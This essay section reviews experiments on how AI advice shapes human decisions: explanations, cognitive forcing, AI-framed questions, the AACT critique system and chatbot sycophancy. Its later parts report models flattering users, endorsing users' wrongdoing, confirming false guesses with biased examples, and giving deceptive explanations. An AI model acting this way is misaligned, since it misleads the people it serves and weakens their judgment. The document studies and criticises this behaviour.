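The meal experiment's explanations did not stop people from following bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in a larger set of experiments with 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could correct the other's mistakes.

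On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and when the words behind the answer were also highlighted, they got 88%. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues infer that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent, rather than examining each explanation.

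Explanations can also lead people to skip the reading that would have exposed an error. If a book review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, and the AI calls it positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may stop there. Among participants who said they had used the highlights on reviews, around three in ten said they used them to read faster. Bansal and colleagues also tested highlighting the strongest evidence on both sides whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one.

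Showing the AI's confidence worked better because people could see where to be careful. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted its answers on the first group and judged the second alone with 82% accuracy would get (24 + 20.5) ÷ 50, or 89%, which is what people who saw the AI's confidence achieved. Some participants described a rule like this, such as accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was above 85%. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the AI was at different confidence levels. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to the explanation made no significant difference.

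Where the advice appears may also matter. On the law-school questions, the AI's answers appeared in a separate panel, and people more often said they used them to check their own answers. On the reviews, where the AI's highlights lay over the text, people more often used the AI as a starting point. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the layout may not be the reason.

### When checking is cheap

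Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They propose that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, usually without being aware of it. To test this, they asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time and showed its proposed path as an explanation. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

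Drawing the path on the maze reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve, but not clearly in small and medium ones. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right, up" was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it themselves. In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond the wall it crossed was shown in blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. Overreliance also fell when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

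An invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of mazes, a right answer pays 50 cents, and checking always reveals a mistake and leads to the right exit. Checking then earns 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents, on average. Someone who would pay 3 cents to avoid the effort of checking a drawn path should check it. If they would pay 15 cents to avoid tracing written directions, they should accept the AI's answer without checking. If a right answer pays only one cent, checking earns 0.2 cents on average and neither format is worth the effort. The same is true if the payment stays at 50 cents but the AI is wrong on only 2% of mazes, because checking then earns one cent on average.

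Cognitive forcing changes how much time and effort people save by accepting advice without thinking. Someone who has already chosen an answer has done most of the thinking, so noticing that the AI disagrees takes little effort. With a 30-second wait, people no longer save time by accepting advice at once, but thinking still takes effort and they can look at their phones instead.

The two sets of findings are compatible, but the maze result probably applies to fewer explanations than the paper's title suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every faulty explanation contained a visible fault, whereas a chatbot can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer without one. The meal experiment is also awkward for the theory. If the AI had missed the rice, rice was missing from its list of ingredients, and comparing the list with the photo would have taken seconds. Most people still didn't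 catch the mistake. Checking has to be easy, but people also need to know what to check, and a missing ingredient is much harder to notice than a line through a maze wall.

### Forcing people to examine an AI's plan

The meal advice was a single choice, but language models also write plans and long drafts, which people can misjudge in more ways. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts on such output with 214 people. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

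One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". People missed the planted faults least often after the assumptions prompt and most often after the what-if prompt, and the difference between those two was significant. But no prompt differed significantly from the control, so the raw results don't show that any of them works better than no prompt.

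The control group was a demanding comparison because all participants had to rate the work twice and write feedback, with a bonus for doing it well. Most people scrutinize a draft less than that before sending it. The prompts might have made more difference to people who could simply press "accept".

Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and its results contradict the raw ones in two ways. The adjusted odds of accurate feedback after the assumptions prompt were 0.45 times those in the control group, although the prompt had the highest raw accuracy of all. People also did better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones after adjustment, but worse in the raw results. Both reversals would occur if inaccurate feedback had been counted as accurate in the analysis and vice versa. In that case, the prompt more than doubled the odds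 of accuracy (1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.2). Ghosh and colleagues mention no such error, so for now the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The experiment also complicates the supposed trade-off between making people think and giving them a tool they like. People rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, even though it was more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt and did not make them significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt and the control, seven called the control the least useful. One said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process", but most seemed to welcome some structure.

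Other recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. In another study it cites, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than showing all of it did. That fits the maze results, since a complete solution is easier to check. *Who Does What?* (2026) suggests that forcing can sometimes worsen automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions. It bases this on research into steps meant to help people catch a language model's false statements, such as reading first or highlighting passages.

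### When friction only adds time or distrust

A pause helps only if the person can use it to recall or check something relevant. Ruth already knew about her pension, so a moment's thought might have brought it to mind. Most people in the film quiz could have thought for 30 seconds without remembering the colour of a team's uniform, so they needed a source to check.

Friction can also do harm when the AI is usually right. In the meal experiment, forcing raised people's accuracy in finding the right ingredient by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. Over 100 meals with 25 AI errors, people would gain 4.75 right answers and lose 3.75. If the wait worked as well as the average forcing design, they would wait a total of 50 minutes to get one more answer right. With only ten AI errors, they would wait just as long and get two or three fewer right.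 On these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The threshold would be lower where following a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one, as it often is in medicine.

A prompt that appears before every answer may also stop working, because users could start clicking through it without thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

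Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where a model predicts that doing so will substantially improve the decision. The AI's confidence could help pick those cases. On the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI was wrong on 28% of its less confident answers and 4% of its confident ones. If the gains and losses from the meal experiment carried over, a pause would help on the less confident answers and do harm on the confident ones. Pausing only on the less confident answers would involve half as much waiting as pausing on all of them. It would cover seven of the AI's eight errors but miss the one the AI made with high confidence.

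## Logic and house-price experiments: questions and critique in place of recommendations

The meal-planning screens changed when or how people saw the AI's advice. A system can also ask a question that points to a possible flaw instead of giving its verdict. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as "AI-framed questioning". Its 204 participants read statements on socially divisive topics and judged whether each was logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given, whether or not those reasons are true.

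Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the statements with its question. Both appear below, shortened, next to an invented example of an ordinary explanation.

| | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Statement | Government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity. Britain ended up repealing its 2010 Equality Bill. |
| Explanation | This is invalid, because the failure of one bill does not show that every other government action would fail. |
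| Question | If one British bill did not produce equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action can? |

With the explanation, the reader learns what is wrong, whereas the question draws attention to the same gap, between one bill and everything a government might do, and leaves the reader to decide whether it matters. People who saw questions detected flawed statements significantly better than people who saw explanations or got no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* also reports that those who saw questions wanted more information before making up their minds.

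Microsoft recommends the technique as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but this experiment can't show that it does. The AI was always correct, so nobody had wrong advice to follow. People in the explanation group could have scored perfectly by agreeing with the AI every time. If questions helped more than explanations, they did so by getting people to recognise flaws that the AI had correctly identified. Perhaps people resist being told that a statement they agree with is invalid, and resist less when they work it out themselves.

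People can also detect more flaws because they have become more suspicious in general, just as overreliance can fall because people distrust the AI. If the questions also made people reject more sound statements, they could detect more flaws without getting more answers right overall.

### Examining the user's own argument

Someone other than the user wrote the statements in that experiment. Tian and colleagues instead built a system, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT), that examines the user's own reasons. They based it on a theory of how people decide under time pressure. In this theory, a person first recognises a familiar pattern and then, if there is time and enough at stake, looks for flaws in that first judgment and corrects them.

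Participants judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low (under $100,000), medium ($100,000 to $200,000) or high (over $200,000) price. They saw eight features of each house, chose a price band, ticked the features that supported their choice and rated their confidence. A statistical model trained on past sales then tested each participant's argument.

The test works by counterfactual analysis, which means changing one thing and seeing what else changes. The model normally needs all eight features. To find out how well a shorter list supports the user's choice, the system fills in the missing features with many sampled values and averages the model's predictions. It then adds or removes one feature at a time:

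Effect of a feature = model's confidence in the user's choice with the feature − its confidence without it

The system ignores changes in the model's confidence of four percentage points or less. If adding a feature that the user left out changes the confidence by more than that, the argument is incomplete. If removing a feature that the user ticked raises the confidence by more than that, the feature is unreliable support. The system also looks for the set of features that most strongly supports a different price band. It reports a conflict if the model's confidence in that band is above one in three, the chance of picking the right band at random.

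In an invented example, a 55-year-old house has 2,000 square feet of living area, two fireplaces and an average kitchen. A participant says it sold for a high price, ticks living area, fireplaces and kitchen, and is 70% confident. Based on those three features, the model is 58% confident that the price was high.

| Change to her argument | Model's confidence in "high" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove living area | 58% → 36% | Agreement |
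| Remove fireplaces | 58% → 49% | Agreement |
| Add number of bedrooms | 58% → 60% | Too small to mention |
| Add age | 58% → 40% | Incomplete |
| Remove kitchen, after adding age | 40% → 49% | Unreliable |

The system begins with the points of agreement, which are living area and fireplaces. It then asks how her confidence would change if she added the house's age to her argument. She moves a slider down five points. After she answers, the system reveals that adding age lowers its own confidence by 18 points.

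It also shows her past sales. Of 20 houses that match her three features, 11 sold for a high price (55%). Ten of the 20 were also 55 years old, and three of those ten sold for a high price (30%). The sales therefore suggest a drop of 25 points, compared with her estimate of five and the model's 18. The evidence is thin, since two more high-priced sales among those ten would have cut the drop to 15 points. When too few houses match, the system can report that no figure is available.

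She adds age to her argument, then goes through the same three steps for the kitchen and removes it. Finally, the system asks how confident she would be in a medium price based only on the house's age, kitchen and condition. She says 60%, and the system shows her its own figure, 74%. She switches to "medium", and then learns that the house had sold for $185,000. The system never shows her which price it would predict from all eight features.

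The final challenge is less informative than it looks. About 63% of the houses in the data sold for a medium price, so the model would be roughly 63% confident in "medium" before it received any information about a particular house. With the most favourable features selected, that confidence would rarely fall below one in three. Almost anyone who answered "low" or "high" would therefore see an argument for "medium", whether or not they were right.

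### Less agreement with wrong predictions, and with right ones

Tian and colleagues tested AACT with 402 people in four groups. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's recommendation with its confidence and an explanation. A third saw evidence for and against each price band, but not which one the model favoured. The fourth used AACT. Everyone judged 20 houses. The three groups with AI had its help only on the middle ten, and the model was right on eight of those.

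| | Recommendation | AACT |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Matched it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Failed to match it when it was right (underreliance) | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to its answer after an initial disagreement | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

The recommendation and evidence groups were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The AACT group did not differ significantly from any other group. When Tian and colleagues gave each price band equal weight, so that the many medium-priced houses did not dominate, there were no significant differences between the groups.

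Based on the reliance figures, the AACT group got at most 67% of the answers right and the recommendation group at most 70%. The model's predictions were right 80% of the time. If the changes in reliance carried over to other models, and everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer, AACT would produce more right answers than a plain recommendation only when the model was wrong more than about 38% of the time (7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 12.7)). A similar calculation for the meal experiment gave about 21%.

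Even the fall in overreliance is hard to attribute to the critique. AACT users never saw the model's prediction, so "overreliance" here means giving the same wrong answer as the model without knowing its answer. Many of those matches were probably ordinary mistakes about houses with misleading details. Hiding the prediction could have lowered the number even if nobody thought harder.

The evidence group, which saw a balanced list of evidence for and against each answer, is a better comparison because its screen also hid the prediction. AACT's critique made people less likely than the evidence list did to switch to the model's answer when they initially disagreed with it. They switched 24.3% of the time with AACT and 39.3% with the evidence list, a significant difference. But the only significant reduction in overreliance was relative to the recommendation group, so the experiment doesn't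 show that AACT protects people from errors better than the evidence list does.

AACT made no significant difference to learning, either in people's first answers during the assisted stage or in the five houses they judged alone at the end. Each unassisted test had only five houses, so one lucky guess changes a score by 20 points, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Was the extra effort worth it?

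People found AACT more mentally demanding than working alone or getting a recommendation, and said it took more effort than any of the other three conditions. In *AI as Extraherics*, Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) offer a way to judge that effort. They draw on cognitive load theory, which separates the useful effort of understanding a subject from the wasted effort of coping with how it is presented, and argue that AI should increase the useful kind.

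AACT probably increased both. Some users said it made them think about why they were choosing an answer, while others complained of too much information or began to doubt themselves. Of the 102 who gave usable comments, 75 said they would have preferred a direct recommendation and 22 preferred AACT. One user had a different objection: "I just bought a home 2 years ago. I know best." That experience may not have helped much with this task, because the Ames sales took place between 2006 and 2010.

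Part of the burden came from how Tian and colleagues ran the experiment. The theory behind AACT includes a quick check of whether further thought is worth the time, but they left this out to test every component. Participants had to complete each stage in which the system found a problem. A version for practical use could raise only the most serious problem or let users skip the rest.

The benefits may also depend on the user. Compared with a recommendation, AACT reduced overreliance among people who said they knew something about real estate, but not among those who said they knew little. It also reduced overreliance among people with a university degree, but not among those without one. Someone who understands how a kitchen affects a price may find it easier to judge a claim that removing the kitchen raises the model's confidence by nine points.

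The largest reduction was among the 93 people who called themselves very familiar with AI. In this subgroup, AACT users also did better than people working alone when each price band was weighted equally. But each of the four conditions had only about 23 of these people, and those who worked alone did unusually badly. Tian and colleagues looked at five personal characteristics and many outcomes, so some differences could arise by chance. They would need to choose this subgroup in advance and test it again before a designer relied on the result.

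### Other ways to challenge a user

AACT is one of several designs that replace a recommendation with some kind of discussion. The table follows Tian and colleagues' comparison of them.

| Design | Does the user state reasons? | Does the AI reveal its own answer? | Whose reasoning is examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-framed questions | Only in reply to the AI's question | No | A link between a reason and a conclusion that the AI picked |
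| Hypothesis-driven support | No | No, only evidence on each option | The AI's evidence for and against each option |
| Devil's advocate | No | No, it opposes the user whatever its own view | The AI's objections to the user's choice |
| Human-AI deliberation | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Feedback on the user's rationale | Yes | No | The user's, as a language model assesses it |
| AACT | Yes | No | The user's, as a model trained on the task assesses it |

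The evidence screen in the house-price experiment applied hypothesis-driven support, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. For the 55-year-old house, the screen would list the living area as evidence for a high price and the age as evidence against it, then list the evidence for and against each of the other two price bands. Studies that Tian and colleagues cite found that this approach reduced overreliance and, when the AI performed poorly, improved accuracy. It also requires less of the user than AACT. But someone who has misunderstood how age affects price can read the whole list without discovering the mistake.

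A devil's advocate objects to the user's choice even when that choice is right. Suppose a user correctly judges 65 of 100 houses, and the objections make her switch 20% of the time, whether or not she was right. She would lose 13 right answers and gain at most 7. A devil's advocate improves accuracy only if people keep their right answers much more often than their wrong ones, or if they were usually wrong to begin with.

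Human-AI deliberation lets each side question the other. The user might say that the fireplaces justify a high price, and the AI might reply that it predicts a medium price because of the house's age. This exposes both sides' reasons, but the user also sees the AI's answer and can simply adopt it.

Users who get language-model feedback on a written rationale can make the argument in their own words. AACT only lets them tick features, so it can't distinguish a user who ticks "age" because old houses need repairs from one who does so because old houses have charm. Tian and colleagues object that language-model feedback draws on general knowledge, so it can be plausible without being relevant to the case. They did not test the two methods against each other.

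In Ruth's choice of job, a version of AACT trained on past job changes could flag her pension as a missing reason to stay, but only if its data included when each person's pension vested. A language model could ask about pensions without that data, but it might also ask about her commute, hobbies and five-year plan, and leave her no better able to tell which of these should change her mind.

### Would printed questions do as well?

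If questions help because they make people think, a sheet of good questions might work as well as a chatbot. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) compared the two among 270 secondary-school students who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change, a problem with no single right answer.

One group investigated it with a chatbot that asked for evidence, raised objections and refused to make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with a teacher's help and printed questions that matched the chatbot's as closely as possible. A third covered the material in ordinary lessons. Before and after, every student completed worksheets on seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results, and coders scored each step from one to four points.

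| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation with printed questions | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

About 60% of the 3.4-point gain over ordinary lessons came from the investigation and 40% from replacing printed questions with a chatbot. Without the middle group, the whole gain would appear to come from the AI. The chatbot helped most with planning how to monitor the results. Unlike a printed sheet, a chatbot can ask again when a student's plan for checking whether a flood barrier is working includes nothing measurable.

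That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so a good teacher or a lively class could have affected many students' scores at once. Comparing the chatbot with the printed questions gave a *t* statistic of 4.61, which would be strong evidence if the students were independent. But if each class had 25 students and 10% of the variation in gains was between classes, the statistic would drop to about 2.5. If 20% was between classes, it would drop to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for significance.

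It is also strange that no rating fell in 1,890 before-and-after comparisons (270 students, each rated on seven steps). Even if everyone improved a little, tired students and small inconsistencies between coders should have produced some lower marks the second time. Coders who knew which worksheets came later might have been reluctant to mark anyone down, a possibility that blind scoring would rule out.

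Besides asking questions, the chatbot suggested affected groups and counterarguments that students had missed, and students first had a lesson on checking its claims. A student who wrote about farmers on the second worksheet might have learned to look for affected groups, or might have remembered that the chatbot mentioned farmers. A second test on another subject, such as a water shortage, would help distinguish these explanations. Students who checked the chatbot's claims more often improved more (a correlation of 0.52), but the most diligent students would probably have done both anyway.

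### When the question leads the wrong way

All these systems select the questions, and a person can answer a question well without noticing what it leaves out. For example, the statement about Britain includes the false claim that Britain repealed the 2010 Equality Bill. The bill became the Equality Act, which is still in force. A reader who answers that one bill's failure proves nothing about other government action has judged the logic correctly, but may still come away believing that Britain repealed its equality law, because the question begins with "if" and doesn't prompt the reader to check whether the premise is true.

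The wording of a question can change what people believe. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going when they either "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the "smashed into" group and 14% of the "hit" group remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

A question can also supply a conclusion the user has not reached. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a writing tool with a "Socratic Guide" that is meant to encourage deeper reasoning without prescribing conclusions. In one example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing. The guide asks whether, instead of avoiding collaboration altogether, the student could solve the problem with features such as change tracking. The student never suggested avoiding collaboration, and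 the question already contains a solution. Another question, about which aspects of the documents cause confusion, leaves the student much more to work out. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with users.

Suggestions in medical questions could mislead clinicians. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that shows clinicians questions about treatments for chronic back pain. One question is whether a patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", with a note that this would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. The 46% is the model's prediction for a patient with a different answer. It does not show that raising this patient's expectations would make surgery work better, though a busy reader could easily take it that way.

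Another question in the same prototype asks when the patient had earlier surgery and where on the spine. The model lowers its prediction for anyone who has had an operation, but the clinicians said an operation from 20 years ago may hardly matter. The question brings these details, which the person answering knows but the model lacks, into the decision.

The six spine specialists Fischer and colleagues interviewed generally doubted that the questions would improve their own reflection, because they already considered many of the factors or thought them unimportant. But they saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day and as help for less experienced colleagues. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few of them mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A novice might waste time on such a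 question or assume that the measurement was important.

AACT has some protection against leading users astray, since it asks for their opinion before giving its own and then shows them past sales. But the model was trained on those same sales. If the data contained too few well-kept old houses, both the model and the sales figures could exaggerate the effect of age, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. AACT also picks the features that best support the alternative price. A question that mentions age, kitchen and condition but omits living area is leading, even if every number in it is correct.

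None of these experiments measured how often a misleading question produces a false belief. The nearest evidence is a 589-person experiment on explanations, in which Danry et al. (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false news headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Questions could be safer than explanations because people have to supply the conclusion themselves, but this could also make questions more persuasive, since people may defend a conclusion more firmly if they think it was their own.

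A slanted question is also harder to catch than a wrong recommendation. Researchers can count how often a system recommends the wrong price, but a question such as "How would your confidence change if you added the house's age?" is neither true nor false. They could test the effect of misleading questions by repeating Danry and colleagues' first experiment with an AI that sometimes casts doubt on sound statements. One group would receive the mistaken doubt as an explanation, another would receive it as a question, and a third would receive no feedback. If the questions led fewer people to reject sound statements than the explanations did, questions would be the safer format when the AI is wrong.

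## A rule-guessing experiment: chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

A chatbot can mislead people through the examples it chooses as well as the questions it asks, even if every example is true. People can also mislead themselves with their choice of examples, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" will probably propose 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and become surer. But Wason's rule was just "increasing numbers". Proposing 1-2-3 would have revealed the mistake, but people rarely proposed triples they expected not to fit.

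Looking for cases that fit a guess can be sensible. If someone is looking for something rare, it makes sense to look where they expect to find it. The habit misleads people when their guess is narrower than the real rule, because every case that fits the guess then also fits the rule.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot choose the triples instead. They were studying sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. Models learn it partly from training on people's ratings, since people often rate agreeable replies more highly. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models were sycophantic in 58% of medical and mathematical exchanges.

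The 557 participants played a guessing game with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed a second triple and later a third, and participants guessed and rated again each time. They could not propose triples of their own. The chatbot came in five versions:

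| Version | How the chatbot chose the next triple | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a list of random even triples, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about triples, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by two" | 8.4% |
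| Default | No instructions except to run the game | 5.9% |

Between the first guess and the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with random triples. Most people in every group got the rule wrong, so losing confidence was usually the right response. Yet confidence rose by 10.5 points among people who used the confirming version and got the rule wrong.

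### Why a careful reasoner would be misled too

Batista and Griffiths argue that these users need not be gullible or biased, because even an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who adjusts her belief in a rule according to how well it predicts what she sees, would go wrong if she mistook the chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

Suppose only ten even triples exist, and two of them fit the narrower rule "even numbers rising by two". She starts out thinking that this rule and "all even" are equally likely. If the narrow rule is true, a fair sample will produce 8-10-12 half the time. If the rule is "all even", it will do so a tenth of the time. Seeing 8-10-12 therefore makes the narrow rule five times as likely relative to the other. After three examples that fit it,

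Odds in favour of the narrow rule = (0.5 ÷ 0.1)³ = 125 to 1

The narrow rule is false, but her belief in it has risen from 50% to about 99%. If the chatbot had picked each triple at random from all ten, the chance that all three would fit the narrow rule would have been 0.2³, or 0.008. Any triple that didn't fit would have ruled it out. In the experiment, the chatbot added two triples to the first one, but even two confirming examples would raise her belief to 96%.

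Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about where the examples came from. If she knew that the chatbot was choosing triples to fit her guess, she would expect to see 8-10-12 equally often under either rule, so she would learn nothing from it and stay at 50%.

The derivation also covers many users. For example, 100 people might think the two rules equally likely, with 50 guessing the narrow rule and 50 guessing "all even". The chatbot shows each person one triple drawn from the rule that person guessed. All 50 who guessed the narrow rule see a triple that fits it, and so do 10 of the others. These 60 people now believe in the narrow rule with 83% confidence, while the remaining 40 have ruled it out. The average belief is (60 × 83.3% + 40 × 0%) ÷ 100, which is 50%, the same as before. If the triples had been drawn from the true rule, only 20 people would have seen one that fits the narrow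 rule, and average belief in it would have dropped to 17%.

In symbols, Batista and Griffiths show that

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where *h* is a possible rule, *d*₀ is the first evidence, *d*₁ is the chatbot's example and E is the average over all the guesses and examples. The two sides are equal because the chatbot draws its examples from people's own beliefs, so on average the examples contain nothing that those beliefs did not already predict. Individuals still become surer. If the exchange continued for long enough, about half of the 100 people would be almost certain of the false rule and half of the true one, the same split as in their first guesses.

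UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a separate model in which an agreeable AI also misleads an ideal Bayesian. In that account, the AI affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too.

The same thing could happen to Ruth. If she says she is leaning towards the start-up, a chatbot might mention the higher salary, the two years of funding and the interesting work. All three points could be true. But if the chatbot chose them to fit her leaning, they are weak evidence that she is right, and it was unlikely to mention her pension. She would learn more by asking what usually matters in such a move before saying which way she leans.

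### How well the experiment supports the argument

The best evidence comes from the people who saw random triples. They found the rule about five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 34). The comparisons Batista and Griffiths had planned gave less clear results. Confirming and disconfirming feedback did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule (*p* = 0.14). The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043), but the usual two-sided interval for the difference just includes zero.

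The researchers also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. For finding the rule, their test counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as negligible, which is twice the default version's success rate. The two versions may well have similar effects, but the test doesn't rule out a large relative difference.

About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, perhaps because people gave up when the triples stopped making sense. The difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if the same share of the random group had also left without making a final guess, and all of them would have guessed wrong, the group's success rate would fall only to about 25%, still four times the default group's.

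It is harder to explain why contradicting people worked only half as well as showing them random triples. In the two-rule example, a single triple that contradicts the narrow rule leaves only the other rule. Real people can think of many more rules. Someone who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "increases by two" but can switch to "even numbers rising in equal steps". A random triple such as 40-6-22 contradicts that as well, along with every other rule about rising numbers. A chatbot that always opposes the latest guess still bases its examples on that guess. Examples chosen without regard to the user's opinion may therefore be more useful than automatic opposition, including that of a devil's advocate.

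The random group's results don't quite fit the theory either. An ideal reasoner who saw random triples would become confident in the true rule, but most of these participants gave up their first guess without finding a better one. Since ratings can't go below zero, a fall of 56.8 points means they began, on average, at least 56.8% sure of a rule they had inferred from one triple. The experiment is stronger evidence that biased examples preserve false confidence than that random examples lead people to the truth.

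Biased examples also differ from flattery. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent, yet slightly more of its users found the rule than users of the default or confirming versions. A chatbot could give confirming examples in a cold tone, or praise every guess while showing triples that refute it.

It is unclear whether the default chatbot was deferring to the user. Batista and Griffiths suggest that models may treat a request for help as a request for verification, or may have learned that agreement earns better ratings. But GPT-5.1 might tend to produce tidy sequences such as 8-10-12 whatever the user guesses. Researchers could test this by giving it different guesses after the same 2-4-6 and checking whether its next triple changes. If it doesn't, training the model to be less agreeable would not solve the problem.

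### Agreement about quarrels and politics

People care more about their own quarrels than about a number puzzle. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the writer behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

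Their headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases. The results chart labels each model with its difference from that figure, and the average difference was 48, which seems to mean percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

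In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared replies that endorsed what someone had done with replies that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined being a person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. The table shows how much endorsing replies, relative to disapproving ones, changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

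| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People's judgments did not differ significantly depending on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether they thought a human had written it. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain their effect. For example, someone who complains about a flatmate's noise and reads only about her own right to sleep may not consider whether the flatmate works nights.

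The effects are clear, but part of them may come from the disapproving replies. There was no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the chatbot had only one side of the story. If the flatmate had behaved badly, a user who refused to apologise might have been reasoning well. The imagined conflicts are better evidence about judgment, because a crowd of readers had at least reached a verdict on who was at fault.

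The effects may extend beyond a single quarrel. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*).

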